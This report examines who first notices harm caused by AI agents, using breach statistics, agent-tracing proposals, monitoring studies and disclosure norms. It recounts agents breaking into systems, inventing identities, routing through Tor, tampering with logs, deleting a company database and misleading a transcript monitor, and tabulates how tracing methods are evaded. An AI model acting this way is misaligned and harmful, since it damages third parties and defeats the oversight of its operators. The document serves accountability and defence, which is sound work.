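| Date the operator learned | March 12 | Calculating how long the outsider knew and the operator didn't |

The field for the first detector should give that party's role as well as its name, so that researchers can count detectors outside the operator or outside the developer. Recording how the operator learned of the harm would also help. If the wholesaler had found the problem in its own logs on March 12, it would have detected the harm independently. But it learned from the supplier's complaint, so its date shows only how long the complaint took to arrive.

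Security reporting standards already have codes for how someone discovered an incident, so incident databases wouldn't have to invent their own. Filling in those fields for past incidents would be harder. The Waterloo researchers couldn't find out who had revealed 14 of their 202 incidents, and who noticed an incident is usually less well documented than who made it public, so an accurate database would have many entries marked "unknown".

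Some incidents have no known operator. Richards and colleagues found that 9.4% of the incidents they examined had neither a known developer nor a known deployer, and most of those involved deepfakes. The date the operator learned of the incident would have to stay blank. Leaving these incidents out of the count would remove cases that outsiders had noticed but couldn't trace, which would make outside detection look less common than it is.

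Each entry should also state whose account it relies on. An editor who read only OpenAI's July statement about the Hugging Face break-in might have recorded that OpenAI detected it internally, and would have had to change the entry after the company's August report. Operators could supply some of the dates through the responses the AI Incident Database already invites, though a company worried about a lawsuit may not want to say when it first knew.

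With these fields, a database could show how often outsiders were first to notice the incidents it holds. In World A, this would determine where the figure for the public record fell in the range from 36% to 89%, but the database would still lack the 456 incidents that operators had noticed and never published.

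## What do data breach statistics show about outside discovery?

About half the time, victims of computer break-ins learn of them from somebody else. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates break-ins for clients and publishes figures going back to 2011 on how those clients found out. According to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026), 52% of them discovered the intrusion themselves in 2025, 34% heard from another organisation, and 14% heard from the attacker, usually in a ransom note.

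AI incident databases have no comparable figures. Mandiant counts only how victims learn of a breach, which limits what its statistics can show about AI agents.

### How the figures have changed

Mandiant calls a detection internal if the victim found the intrusion without outside help, for example through a security alarm or an observant employee, and external if an outside party told the victim. It also measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker is inside a system before detection.

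| Year | Victims who learned from someone else | Median days, all cases | Median days, victim learned from someone else | Median days, victim found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 94% | 416 | Not given | Not given |
| 2015 | 53% | 146 | 320 | 56 |
| 2017 | 38% | 101 | 186 | 57.5 |
| 2019 | 53% | 56 | 141 | 30 |
| 2021 | 47% | 21 | 28 | 18 |
| 2022 | 63% | 16 | 19 | 13 |
| 2023 | 54% | 10 | 13 | 9 |
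| 2024 | 57% | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 2025 | 48% | 14 | 25 | 9 |

Between 2015 and 2025, the median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) fell by about 90%. Over the same period, the share of victims who learned of the breach from someone else fell only from 53% to 48%, though it ranged from 38% to 63% in the years between.

Outsiders may notice intrusions quickly even though dwell times are longer when the warning comes from outside. If the police know about a break-in for three weeks before they tell the victim, those weeks count towards the dwell time. Outsiders are also the first to notice only when the victim hasn't, so the intrusions they find tend to be the hardest to spot.

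Mandiant's cases aren't typical of all break-ins either. A company that removes an intruder within an hour may not need to hire investigators, and one that never discovers the break-in won't hire any. The share of all victims who learn of a break-in from outsiders could therefore be higher or lower than Mandiant's figure.

Other security companies report much shorter times. Trustwave (2020) gives a median of two days for break-ins that victims found themselves in 2019, compared with Mandiant's 30. Dark Reading's *Firms Improve Threat Detection but Face Increasingly Disruptive Attacks* reports that CrowdStrike found the average organisation took five days to detect an attack. Some of the gap is probably due to differences in the cases each company counts. Mandiant counts targeted attacks, including espionage by people who try to stay hidden for years, whereas 24% of Trustwave's cases were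 in retail and 22% involved e-commerce systems. Mandiant's series is therefore better for comparing years than for estimating how long a typical break-in lasts. The other companies' figures measure detection speed, so they don't test Mandiant's finding that about half of victims learn of a break-in from someone else.

### Who tells the victims

Mandiant's examples of outside organisations include law enforcement, security companies, industry partners and computer emergency response teams (CERTs). Mandiant gives one combined figure for all of them, so we can't tell how many warnings came from each. Its examples don't include customers, though a customer's warning would fit its definition.

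Some of these organisations can see evidence the victim can't. A security company investigating one break-in may find another victim's passwords on the attacker's server. Similarly, OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files its own agents had stored elsewhere.

Attackers announce themselves mainly when they want money:

| How the victim learned, 2025 | Ransomware cases | Other cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
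| Found it without outside help | 41% | 53% |
| Another organisation | 15% | 37% |
| The attacker | 44% | 10% |

The 10% probably includes cases in which thieves copied data and threatened to publish it but encrypted nothing. In the previous year, attackers announced only 5% of break-ins that didn't involve ransomware, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025).

AI agents rarely tell people about the harm they do, although the agent MJ Rathbun did send Shambaugh a link to its attack on him. Breach statistics are therefore a fairer comparison if they leave out victims who learned of the breach from their attackers. Of the remaining victims, 40% learned of it from another organisation in 2025, down from 50% in 2024.

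### How ransom notes shorten the measured time

Suppose victims discover nine quiet break-ins after 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 days. The median is 50 days. The next year, they discover nine more after the same intervals, plus six in which the attacker leaves a ransom note on the fifth day. The median of all 15 is 20 days, even though victims were no better at finding quiet intruders than before.

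Ransomware also lowered the median dwell time in the Asia-Pacific region in 2019. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) gives a median of 54 days, down from 204 the year before. Ransomware made up 18% of the cases and had a dwell time of zero. Without those cases, the median was 94 days, still less than half the previous year's figure.

A shorter time to discovery can even be a bad sign for defenders. Nick Richard, a senior manager at Mandiant, told TechTarget that ransomware groups were trying to speed up their attacks to get ahead of defenders. If they succeed, the victim hears about the break-in sooner because the damage happens sooner.

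Mandiant's combined median for everyone who learned of a breach from someone else can also be misleading. It rose from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, yet the median for warnings from outside organisations was 26 days in both years, and the median for attackers' own announcements rose only from five days to seven. Attackers still accounted for 29% of outside notices in 2025, so it is surprising that the combined median was so close to the median for outside organisations. Mandiant may have changed how it calculates the combined figure, so the separate figures are safer to use.

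### What moved the figures

Better monitoring probably explains part of the fall in dwell time. Victims who found intruders themselves took 56 days in 2015 and nine in 2025, a drop that attackers' ransom notes can't have caused directly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024* (2024) also shows that break-ins without ransomware came to light after 13 days in 2023, down from 17 in 2022. But the statistics don't compare organisations that bought a particular tool with similar ones that didn't, so they are weak evidence about which tools helped.

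The evidence that ransomware lowers the median is much stronger, because Mandiant publishes figures with and without it. The mix of attackers can also push the median up. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025 largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days.

Organised efforts to warn victims can raise the share who learn of a breach from someone else. That share rose from 47% to 63% in 2022. TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2023) reports that Mandiant thought its own work looking for attacks on Ukraine was the likely reason. But Google Cloud's *Mandiant Unveils M-Trends 2023 Report* (2023) shows that the share also rose in the Americas, from 40% to 55%, so the Ukraine work can't be the whole explanation.

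The share of victims who learned of a breach from outsiders had made a similar jump in 2019, from 41% to 53%. FireEye Mandiant suggested that security companies and the police were warning more victims. It also listed new disclosure norms and compliance changes as possible causes, but didn't measure how much each contributed. It doubted that organisations had become worse at spotting intruders, because their other results were improving. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, many of the warnings concerned the remains of old attacks.

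The share fell again in 2023, to 54%, and Mandiant took this as a sign that organisations were getting better at detection. That may be true, but Mandiant also investigated fewer government break-ins that year, possibly because it had less new work related to the war in Ukraine. Some of the fall could therefore be a return to normal after an unusual 2022.

The cause of the latest rise in internal detection, from 43% to 52%, is similarly uncertain. Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher treats it as an improvement in what organisations can see on their own systems (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*). But the share could also have risen because police and security companies gave fewer warnings, since internal and external detection add up to 100%. Ransomware victims are less likely to find the break-in themselves, and ransomware fell from 21% of Mandiant's cases to 13%. This explains only a small part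 of the rise, because internal detection would still have reached about 50% if ransomware had stayed at 21% and nothing else had changed.

### How far the figures apply to AI agents

In an ordinary break-in, the attacker knows about it from the start, so Mandiant has no reason to count whether anybody told the attacker. When an agent breaks into a system without its operator's knowledge, the victim may be unaware too, and either could learn about it from the other.

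Mandiant's internal and external categories can therefore be reversed from the operator's side. Mandiant would class Hugging Face's discovery of intruders in its systems as internal, although Hugging Face was an outside party to OpenAI. When Anthropic found break-ins in its own records and notified the victims, Mandiant would class those notices as external.

The 48% figure therefore doesn't measure how often outside parties notice an agent's break-in first, because the 52% of victims who found the intruder themselves are outside parties too. Estimating that would require the share of cases in which the agent's operator noticed before any outside party. Breach statistics don't record that share, and they also leave out many of the harms that agents cause without breaking in, such as MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh or the useless replies to Fedora's bug reports.

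The statistics support the warning from Anthropic's cases that an operator can't take silence as a sign that its agents have harmed nobody. Many of Mandiant's clients learned of a break-in from somebody else, and even those that found it themselves typically took more than a week. These statistics are stronger evidence than two victims can provide because they cover many organisations over many years.

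The exact times may not apply to AI agents, though. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so few of its cases are likely to resemble the agent incidents of 2026. Agents as clumsy as those at Hugging Face should be easier to notice than a careful spy, but other agents may not be.

Attackers' quick announcements are a poor guide to how soon an operator would come forward. An extortionist has to tell the victim to get paid. An operator has no such incentive, though it may have legal duties to report. Attackers typically announced themselves after seven days. Anthropic's notice to its first victims also came from the side that had broken in, but the earliest of those break-ins was at least 12 weeks old. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, whereas extortionists already know about theirs.

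Outside organisations would probably also find it harder to warn an agent's operator than to warn the victim of a breach. A security company that comes across stolen files can often tell whose they are, but Demir couldn't tell whose agent he had caught. Mandiant counts only warnings that reached a victim, so its figures can't be used to estimate how many warnings about an agent would reach its operator.

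A warning that reaches the agent's operator can achieve more than one that reaches only a victim, because the operator can stop the agent beyond that victim's own systems and search for other victims. Warning a criminal gang about its own break-in would accomplish nothing, so breach statistics can't show how valuable it would be to warn an operator.

Neither side can investigate an old break-in without records from the time. Kutscher writes that intruders using a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep logs for only 90, so those victims may never learn how the intruder got in. In August, Anthropic still had its transcripts of the January break-in, but if the victim kept logs for only 90 days, it had none left from January to compare with them.

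## What can outside parties see, and how far can anyone rely on them?

Outside parties can often see what an agent did to them, but they can seldom tell whose agent it was. The main proposals for tracing agents work best when the operator is willing to be identified. Outside detection is therefore a useful backup to an operator's own monitoring, but a poor replacement for it. There is also little evidence that an operator's own monitoring would be enough by itself.

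### What each side can see

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs and altered files on the affected system | The affected party | What happened there, and when |
| Network addresses | The affected party or a platform | Where the connection came from, which may be a rented server or Tor |
| Account names and email addresses | The affected party or a platform | Which account acted, but not who controlled it |
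| Writing style | Anyone who reads the text | A hint that an AI wrote it |
| Prompts, reasoning and tool calls | The operator, and the developer if it hosts the model | What somebody asked the agent to do, and how it went about it |
| Run and account identifiers | The operator, and the developer if it hosts the model | Which run it was, and which customer's |
| Training records and changes to the model | The developer | Whether a recent change could explain the behaviour |
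| Permissions and settings on a user's computer | The user | What the agent was able to reach |

An affected party can easily misread the evidence it holds. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that a cloud platform may rent its network addresses to a company that runs agents, so the platform, as the registered owner, may know nothing about the agent. Programs also identify themselves to websites with a short label, called a User-Agent string, but anyone can copy another program's label.

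Ezell and colleagues say that to explain an incident, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. An outsider usually has none of these. In 2025, for example, security researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public advisories left out the prompts and reasoning that would show why Copilot had followed the email's instructions. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to have even more access, including the ability to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

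The company hosting the model also sees only part of what happens. It can see the model's input and output text and the account that pays for the model's use, but it can't directly see what the agent's commands do to somebody else's server. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this split the observability gap in *Who Owns This Agent?*. If a stranger complains that an agent attacked a server at three in the morning, the company has little to help it find the right session among all those running at that time. OpenAI's own users can attach a conversation ID to a complaint, which leads staff straight to the logs, but the server's owner has no such ID.

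### How a stranger could trace an agent

#### Agent identifiers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs so that other people would know they were dealing with an agent, and which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggested giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as an ID can identify a particular Boeing 747.

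In the earlier wholesaler example, the supplier would find an ID next to the login that changed its delivery schedule. It would send the ID to the issuer, who could stop that one agent and tell the wholesaler. Existing login tokens don't do this well. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a common type cannot link an agent's activity across sites or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

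*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that model developers supply verifiable information about the model, and that agent developers issue credentials showing who authorised the agent and for what. Cloud platforms would tie those credentials to where the agent runs, so that a thief couldn't use them elsewhere.

This is still mostly guidance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local network addresses, as a person would.

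#### Signed web requests

A signature is harder to fake than a label. Meunier and Major's proposal works like this:

1. The company providing the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent's software signs each request to a website with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
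4. If the signature is valid, the website can record the address, limit or block its traffic, or complain to whoever controls it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has taken up the proposal but hasn't finished it. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, last revised their version in August 2026, and a working-group draft replaced it in September. Some software already implements the proposal. But only one of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests, and only seven published even a stable label and a list of network addresses. According to the September draft, most web requests carry no signature.

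A valid signature proves only that somebody holding the key signed the request. It doesn't identify the operator. With ChatGPT Agent, the signature leads to OpenAI, which would still have to look up the customer. The signature also goes to the website, so other people using the site may never see it. If the agent that argued with Demir had signed its requests, he would still have seen only two GitHub usernames, and GitHub would have had to connect them for him.

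#### Activity logs and planted markers

Once a complaint reaches the right company, the company needs records to check it against. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every action, message and intermediate result so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires this kind of logging.

How long companies keep their logs matters as much as what they record. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a rule violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of data storage unless the law required it. Thirty days would be too short for some of the incidents described earlier. Fedora's contributors raised the alarm after 30 or 50 days, when a provider with a 30-day limit might already have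 deleted the earliest records. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

Someone also has to find the right entry in an AI company's logs. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker where the agent will read it, such as an invented case number in a reply to its email. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, notes when the agent read the marker and asks AI companies to search their logs from around that time. A company that finds the marker can identify the account without showing anyone its other customers' conversations.

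This works very well with a random code that reaches the model unchanged, since no other session is likely to contain it. But software that summarises a page before the model reads it may drop the code, and an operator who wants to hide can remove it. The researchers also tested markers based on meaning, such as a particular combination of topics and moods in a conversation. They planted five such markers in each of a set of synthetic conversations and counted a match when a detector found at least three. This method recognised 96.4% of the marked conversations but also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones.

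At that error rate, a search of 10,000 active conversations would return about 150 innocent ones. A stricter test, which required the detector to find six of nine markers, would reduce this to about 20, but it recognised only 79% of the marked conversations. The company would have to check the results before acting on them to avoid suspending many innocent customers. The experiments were also run in a laboratory, not on an AI company's live traffic.

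Planting a marker might not be necessary. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage the agent read can serve as one if nothing else in the logs from that time contains it. The agent in AISI's test read and answered Demir's warning, so Anthropic might have been able to use the warning's text to trace the agent from GitHub to AISI's account, but only if somebody had sent Anthropic the text and it had searchable logs of the run.

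#### What defeats these methods

| Method | The agent or operator hides | The agent uses a stolen account or key | The agent runs on an open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers | The agent can pose as a human, who needs no agent ID | The ID points to the victim of the theft, unless it works only on the owner's machines | Whoever runs the model decides whether it has an ID |
| Signed requests | The agent sends unsigned requests or signs from a new web address | The stolen key keeps working until websites refresh their copies of the published keys | The operator decides whether to sign |
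| Logs and markers | Rewriting what the agent reads can remove the markers, though its work may suffer | The logs lead to the account's real owner | A company hosting the model may have logs, but an operator using its own hardware has the only copy |

All three are most promising for accidents, in which an honest operator would want to know what its agent was doing. Even then, the agent may hide without the operator's knowledge. The agent, not AISI, created miraholt31 and Lena Brandt. An identifier would have helped only if software outside the agent's control had attached it to everything the agent sent, including traffic through Tor.

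### The case against relying on outsiders

An agent has often done some damage by the time an outsider notices it. PyPI removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Demir did stop an attack in time, but only because he looked at the code before the developer accepted it. An operator's monitor, by contrast, can in principle block an action before it leaves the operator's network.

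The people who notice the harm are often badly placed to deal with it. Demir was a student without an internship, and Fedora's developers spent hours reviewing an agent's work and then had to remove it. None of them benefited from the agents that caused the trouble. An operator that saves money by not watching its agents shifts part of the burden to people like them, who never agreed to take it on.

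Outsiders also miss quiet harms, as the victims in Anthropic's cases did, and they sometimes blame the wrong party. If somebody really had stolen the Fedora account, publicly accusing its owner would have hurt the victim of the theft. Tracing tools could make such mistakes more damaging, because a match in a company's logs looks like proof. Chocron and colleagues want the company's abuse team or a court to review each match before anyone acts on it.

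### The case for relying on them anyway

Outsiders know some things that an operator's monitor has to infer. The owner of a database knows that it is real and that nobody gave the agent permission to use it, whatever the agent writes. Anthropic's transcript monitor had to infer this from the agent's records, and it got it wrong when Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Outsiders also have less reason than developers to stay silent, and a victim can go public without asking the operator. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn from their own incidents. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face and its silence about the German wiki are examples.

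An outsider can be independent of the operator and still be unreliable. A security company can win customers with a dramatic discovery, and a victim may deny a breach out of embarrassment. In the Mexican case, Gambit's account conflicted with those of the government bodies that denied a breach, so at least one of these outsiders was wrong.

### Would internal monitoring be enough?

#### METR's 44 incidents

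METR writes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents in its catalogue if companies had applied it. The agents left evidence in the logs in every case, but this doesn't show that a monitor would have recognised it.

METR collected the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All 44 cases left evidence, but this is largely to be expected because the catalogue leaves out incidents that nobody caught.

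Some of the 44 would also have been hard to recognise. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer inspection. Intact logs aren't enough, since the monitor that flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions had access to the transcript. Logs may also be altered. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

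METR has more direct evidence about how well monitors work. For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers gave agents a second task alongside their main one, and had another model review their actions and flag any that were pursuing a different goal. Accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was compared with the agent. This can be a problem for a company testing its best model, because it may have no stronger model to use as a monitor. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

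The words "if applied" may be the strongest part of METR's remark, because OpenAI had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning but wasn't running them on the tests that led to the break-in. Many failures may be as simple, and better monitoring could fix those without help from outsiders.

#### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI writes that the safeguards on its products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. As evidence, it says that its filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged agents' responses in ExploitGym, and that in preliminary experiments an "auto-review" model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was tested on. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer raised false alarms.

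The claim is plausible for this incident, because the agents were openly hacking, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen with an agent doing ordinary work. Auto-review examines only actions that need elevated permissions, and OpenAI only recommends it to customers, so some may not use it. The agent in ExploitGym was also assigned to exploit software, which is what the filters are meant to detect. An agent that tampers with a supplier's schedule while ordering stock might not trigger them.

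In its July post, Anthropic wrote, without giving data, that the safeguards on its public models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". Its later work supports this for the three main incidents. But Anthropic's public safeguards have let other harm through. PocketOS's agent was running on a commercially available Claude model when it deleted the company's database. And if Gambit was right, a hacker used Claude to break into Mexican government systems before Anthropic stopped him.

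Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's new rule on pausing activity when in doubt might have changed the decision to let its test continue after the June 27 alert, but a better monitor wouldn't have.

### When a second detector helps

The value of a second detector depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches, so a detector that is worse overall can add more than a better one that misses many of the same cases as the first.

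In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, suppose that the 600 incidents operators notice are the ones their monitors catch. The operators could add another monitor that also catches 600, but it would mostly catch the same ones because it works in much the same way. Or they could listen to the outsiders, who notice only 200.

| | Second internal monitor | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents it catches | 600 | 200 |
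| Already caught by the first monitor | 570 | 120 |
| New ones | 30 | 80 |
| Total caught by either detector | 630 | 680 |

Here the outsiders catch a third as many incidents as the second monitor but add more than twice as many new ones. OpenAI draws a similar lesson about security from the Hugging Face break-in. It says companies should use several overlapping but independent controls, because agents can find the weakness in any one of them.

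Two detectors fail together when the same thing defeats both. Two monitors that rely on the agent's written reasoning may both be misled when that reasoning is wrong. An intruder who attacks the monitoring system can defeat every monitor that depends on it, and OpenAI's agents did read credentials belonging to one of the company's monitoring tools. Outsiders can have this problem too. When an agent logs in with a valid password, the login may look normal to both the operator's monitor and the account owner. If a victim checks suspicious code with the same AI model that wrote it, the model may miss the same thing twice. But Claude did recognise the malware when Demir asked about it, even though another Claude model had produced it.

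An operator can also use outside reports and its own alerts to check each other. A complaint is a good reason to search the logs, and a worrying log entry is a reason to ask the owner of the affected system what happened. If the operator stopped an agent only when its monitor flagged an incident and an outsider also reported it, it would act on just 120 of the 1,000 incidents in the example. If it treated every complaint as proof, it would sometimes punish the wrong customer.

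That works only if complaints reach the operator. If the operator hears about only a quarter of the 80 incidents that outsiders alone noticed, it learns of 20 more incidents, for a total of 620, and would have done better with the second monitor. It would have to hear about at least 30 of the 80 to match that monitor. Victims whose complaints never arrived could still change their passwords or restore their files, but the agent could do the same thing to somebody else.

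## Do the norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities give victims a way to report?

The norms for disclosing software vulnerabilities give victims a way to send a report, but little assurance that anyone will act on it in time. They suit a researcher who has found a weakness in a company's software and can wait for a fix, whereas someone whose systems an AI agent is attacking needs the operator to stop the agent within hours. Of the largest developers, OpenAI has the most suitable route, a channel for reporting security incidents, but the company gives no response time for it. The complaint desks that internet providers run for victims of spam and hacking are closer to what these victims need.

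### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a set of customs for fixing a security weakness before attackers learn about it. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately tells the vendor, the company that makes the software, and explains how to reproduce the problem.
2. The vendor confirms that the weakness is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The vendor prepares a fix, usually a software update called a patch.
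4. On an agreed date, the vendor and the finder publish advisories that explain the problem and how to get the patch.

People who find a software vulnerability typically give the vendor 90 days before they go public, according to Tech Brew. Waiting to publish keeps attackers from using the vulnerability before a patch exists, and the deadline stops the vendor from putting off a response indefinitely.

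If the vendor doesn't reply, the finder can warn the vendor and then publish, or ask for help from a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the best known. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that staff first check the report and may turn down even a valid one, for example because the problem is minor or they lack the time. If they accept it, they plan to publish 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, unless they agree another date with the finder.

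For vendors, the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the problem internally. Many companies also put a file called security.txt at a standard address on their websites that tells people who find vulnerabilities where to report them. Anthropic's file links to a form on HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. OpenAI's links to Bugcrowd, a similar service, and gives an email address.

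Finders can get into legal trouble for probing other people's systems, so some vendors offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows their rules. Some vendors also run bug bounties, which pay finders for useful reports.

AI companies use the same disclosure norms when they find vulnerabilities themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities the company finds in other companies' software, such as the one it reported to JFrog after its agents had attacked Artifactory.

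### What came of the plan to extend this to AI

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and co-authors proposed a similar system for flaws in AI models, which include biased or false output as well as security problems. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises the three parts of the proposal:

- a standard report form, with rules of good conduct for the people who use it
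- legal and technical protection for good-faith researchers, so that a company doesn't sue them or ban their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to the developers concerned and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

The centre matters because a trick that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how the centre could route reports. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concerned them. Meta might subscribe to the name of one of its models, and a government agency to everything about cybersecurity.

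The form has made the most progress. On July 1, 2026, Longpre's group released FLARE-AI, a free tool for writing a report once and sending it to many organisations. The group developed it with 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). A reporter has to fill in only six fields. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call it a demo and say that it delivers reports to only a few organisations so far. The tool also keeps no central store of reports, so it doesn't track whether developers fix anything, which was the proposed centre's other job.

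Company policies were slow to change. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 46 of the 264 AI vendors it examined (17%) had taken steps to encourage reports of AI vulnerabilities. Most commonly, a vendor had a disclosure policy but hadn't updated it for AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies how their safeguards could be bypassed.

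Even full adoption would have helped researchers more than victims. FLARE-AI's designers asked security researchers to test early versions by reporting flaws they had found. They consulted developers, academics, coordinators and bounty platforms, but victims weren't one of the groups. (Hugging Face did take part, as an AI developer, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into it.)

### What developers accept in late 2026

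Before building their tool, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI problems. Here are the developers' four forms and three others that accept reports about any company's systems:

| Where to report | What it accepts | About whose systems | Required fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Anthropic's | 5 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | Google's | 8–9 |
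| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | OpenAI's | 4 |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" form | Safety incidents | OpenAI's | 6–9 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Anyone's | 13 |
| CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | Anyone's | 18–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Anyone's | 7 |

Three of the developers' four forms are for reporting vulnerabilities, but an agent may break into a stranger's server without exposing a vulnerability in its developer's products. A victim who doesn't know whose agent it is could report to CISA, but CISA's form has the most required fields in the table, and the victim would have to fill them in during an attack. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and CERT/CC's, let people report anonymously.

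#### How a wiki moderator would have fared

The German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board is a good test of these routes. According to Nolan, its moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June 2026. The agents kept posting, and one left a workaround on a backup page for the others. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. Anyone can choose such a name, but the names would have been reason enough for the moderators to write to the company.

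A moderator who wanted to report harm caused by an AI agent today would find several routes, but none clearly meant for such reports. OpenAI accepts reports of security vulnerabilities in its products and aims to acknowledge them within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). But that policy excludes its models' behaviour and refers people with AI safety concerns to "dedicated channels".

One of those channels is OpenAI's bounty for safety problems, which covers ways to manipulate ChatGPT Agent into doing harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. Researchers must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, and any accounts that play the victim must be their own test accounts. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but a moderator whose real wiki is filling up with an agent's messages can't meet them.

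The closest match to a reporting channel for victims is on OpenAI's security page, which asks people to submit an encrypted report of a security incident "immediately". It's unclear whether this includes harm that OpenAI's agents cause elsewhere or only incidents affecting OpenAI. The page gives no response time. It also requires senders to share the information "unconditionally", which could deter a victim whose logs contain customers' data.

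Anthropic has closed its separate disclosure programme and now directs those reports to its bug bounty. It also takes reports by email. In a 2024 post carried in HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company gave an address for safety problems and asked for enough detail to replicate them. A victim usually can't replicate what an agent did without knowing its instructions, its tools or even which model it used.

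The policies don't show how staff treat urgent messages, so a victim who wrote "your agent is attacking us now" to any of these addresses might still get a quick answer but couldn't count on one. If Hugging Face had known whose agents they were and had reported them on Saturday, July 11, when they entered its production systems, an acknowledgement would have been due by Wednesday, July 15, under OpenAI's three-day target for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face had removed the agents by itself two days before that.

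OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, sets out a more systematic process for investigating and disclosing cases in which the company's models behave in unintended ways. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new process as one for reporting safety issues internally. The process could lead OpenAI's staff to tell the public more, but it doesn't give the people its agents affect a way to report problems.

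### Why a victim doesn't fit the usual roles

CERT/CC lists five roles in coordinated disclosure: the finder, the reporter, the vendor, the deployer who installs the fix, and the coordinator. A victim can act as finder and reporter, but first has to know who the vendor is. That is usually easy with ordinary software, but Sinan Can Demir had only two GitHub usernames from which to identify the vendor, and the agent had invented both.

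FLARE-AI doesn't solve this either, because its automatic routing relies on the reporter to name the model involved. A victim who couldn't do that could manually select every developer on the list. Each developer would then have to search its records for an agent that was probably somebody else's. This might be worth doing for a serious attack, but developers would soon tire of it if people reported every suspicious login this way.

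#### Secrecy and deadlines

Anthropic's bounty rules ask finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. This protects users if the vulnerability has not been fixed. But a victim of an attack may need to tell the police, its customers and its hosting company immediately.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion three days after stopping it. If it had waited the customary 90 days, the public would have learned of the intrusion on October 11. Anthropic might then have searched its old tests and notified the victims months later than it did.

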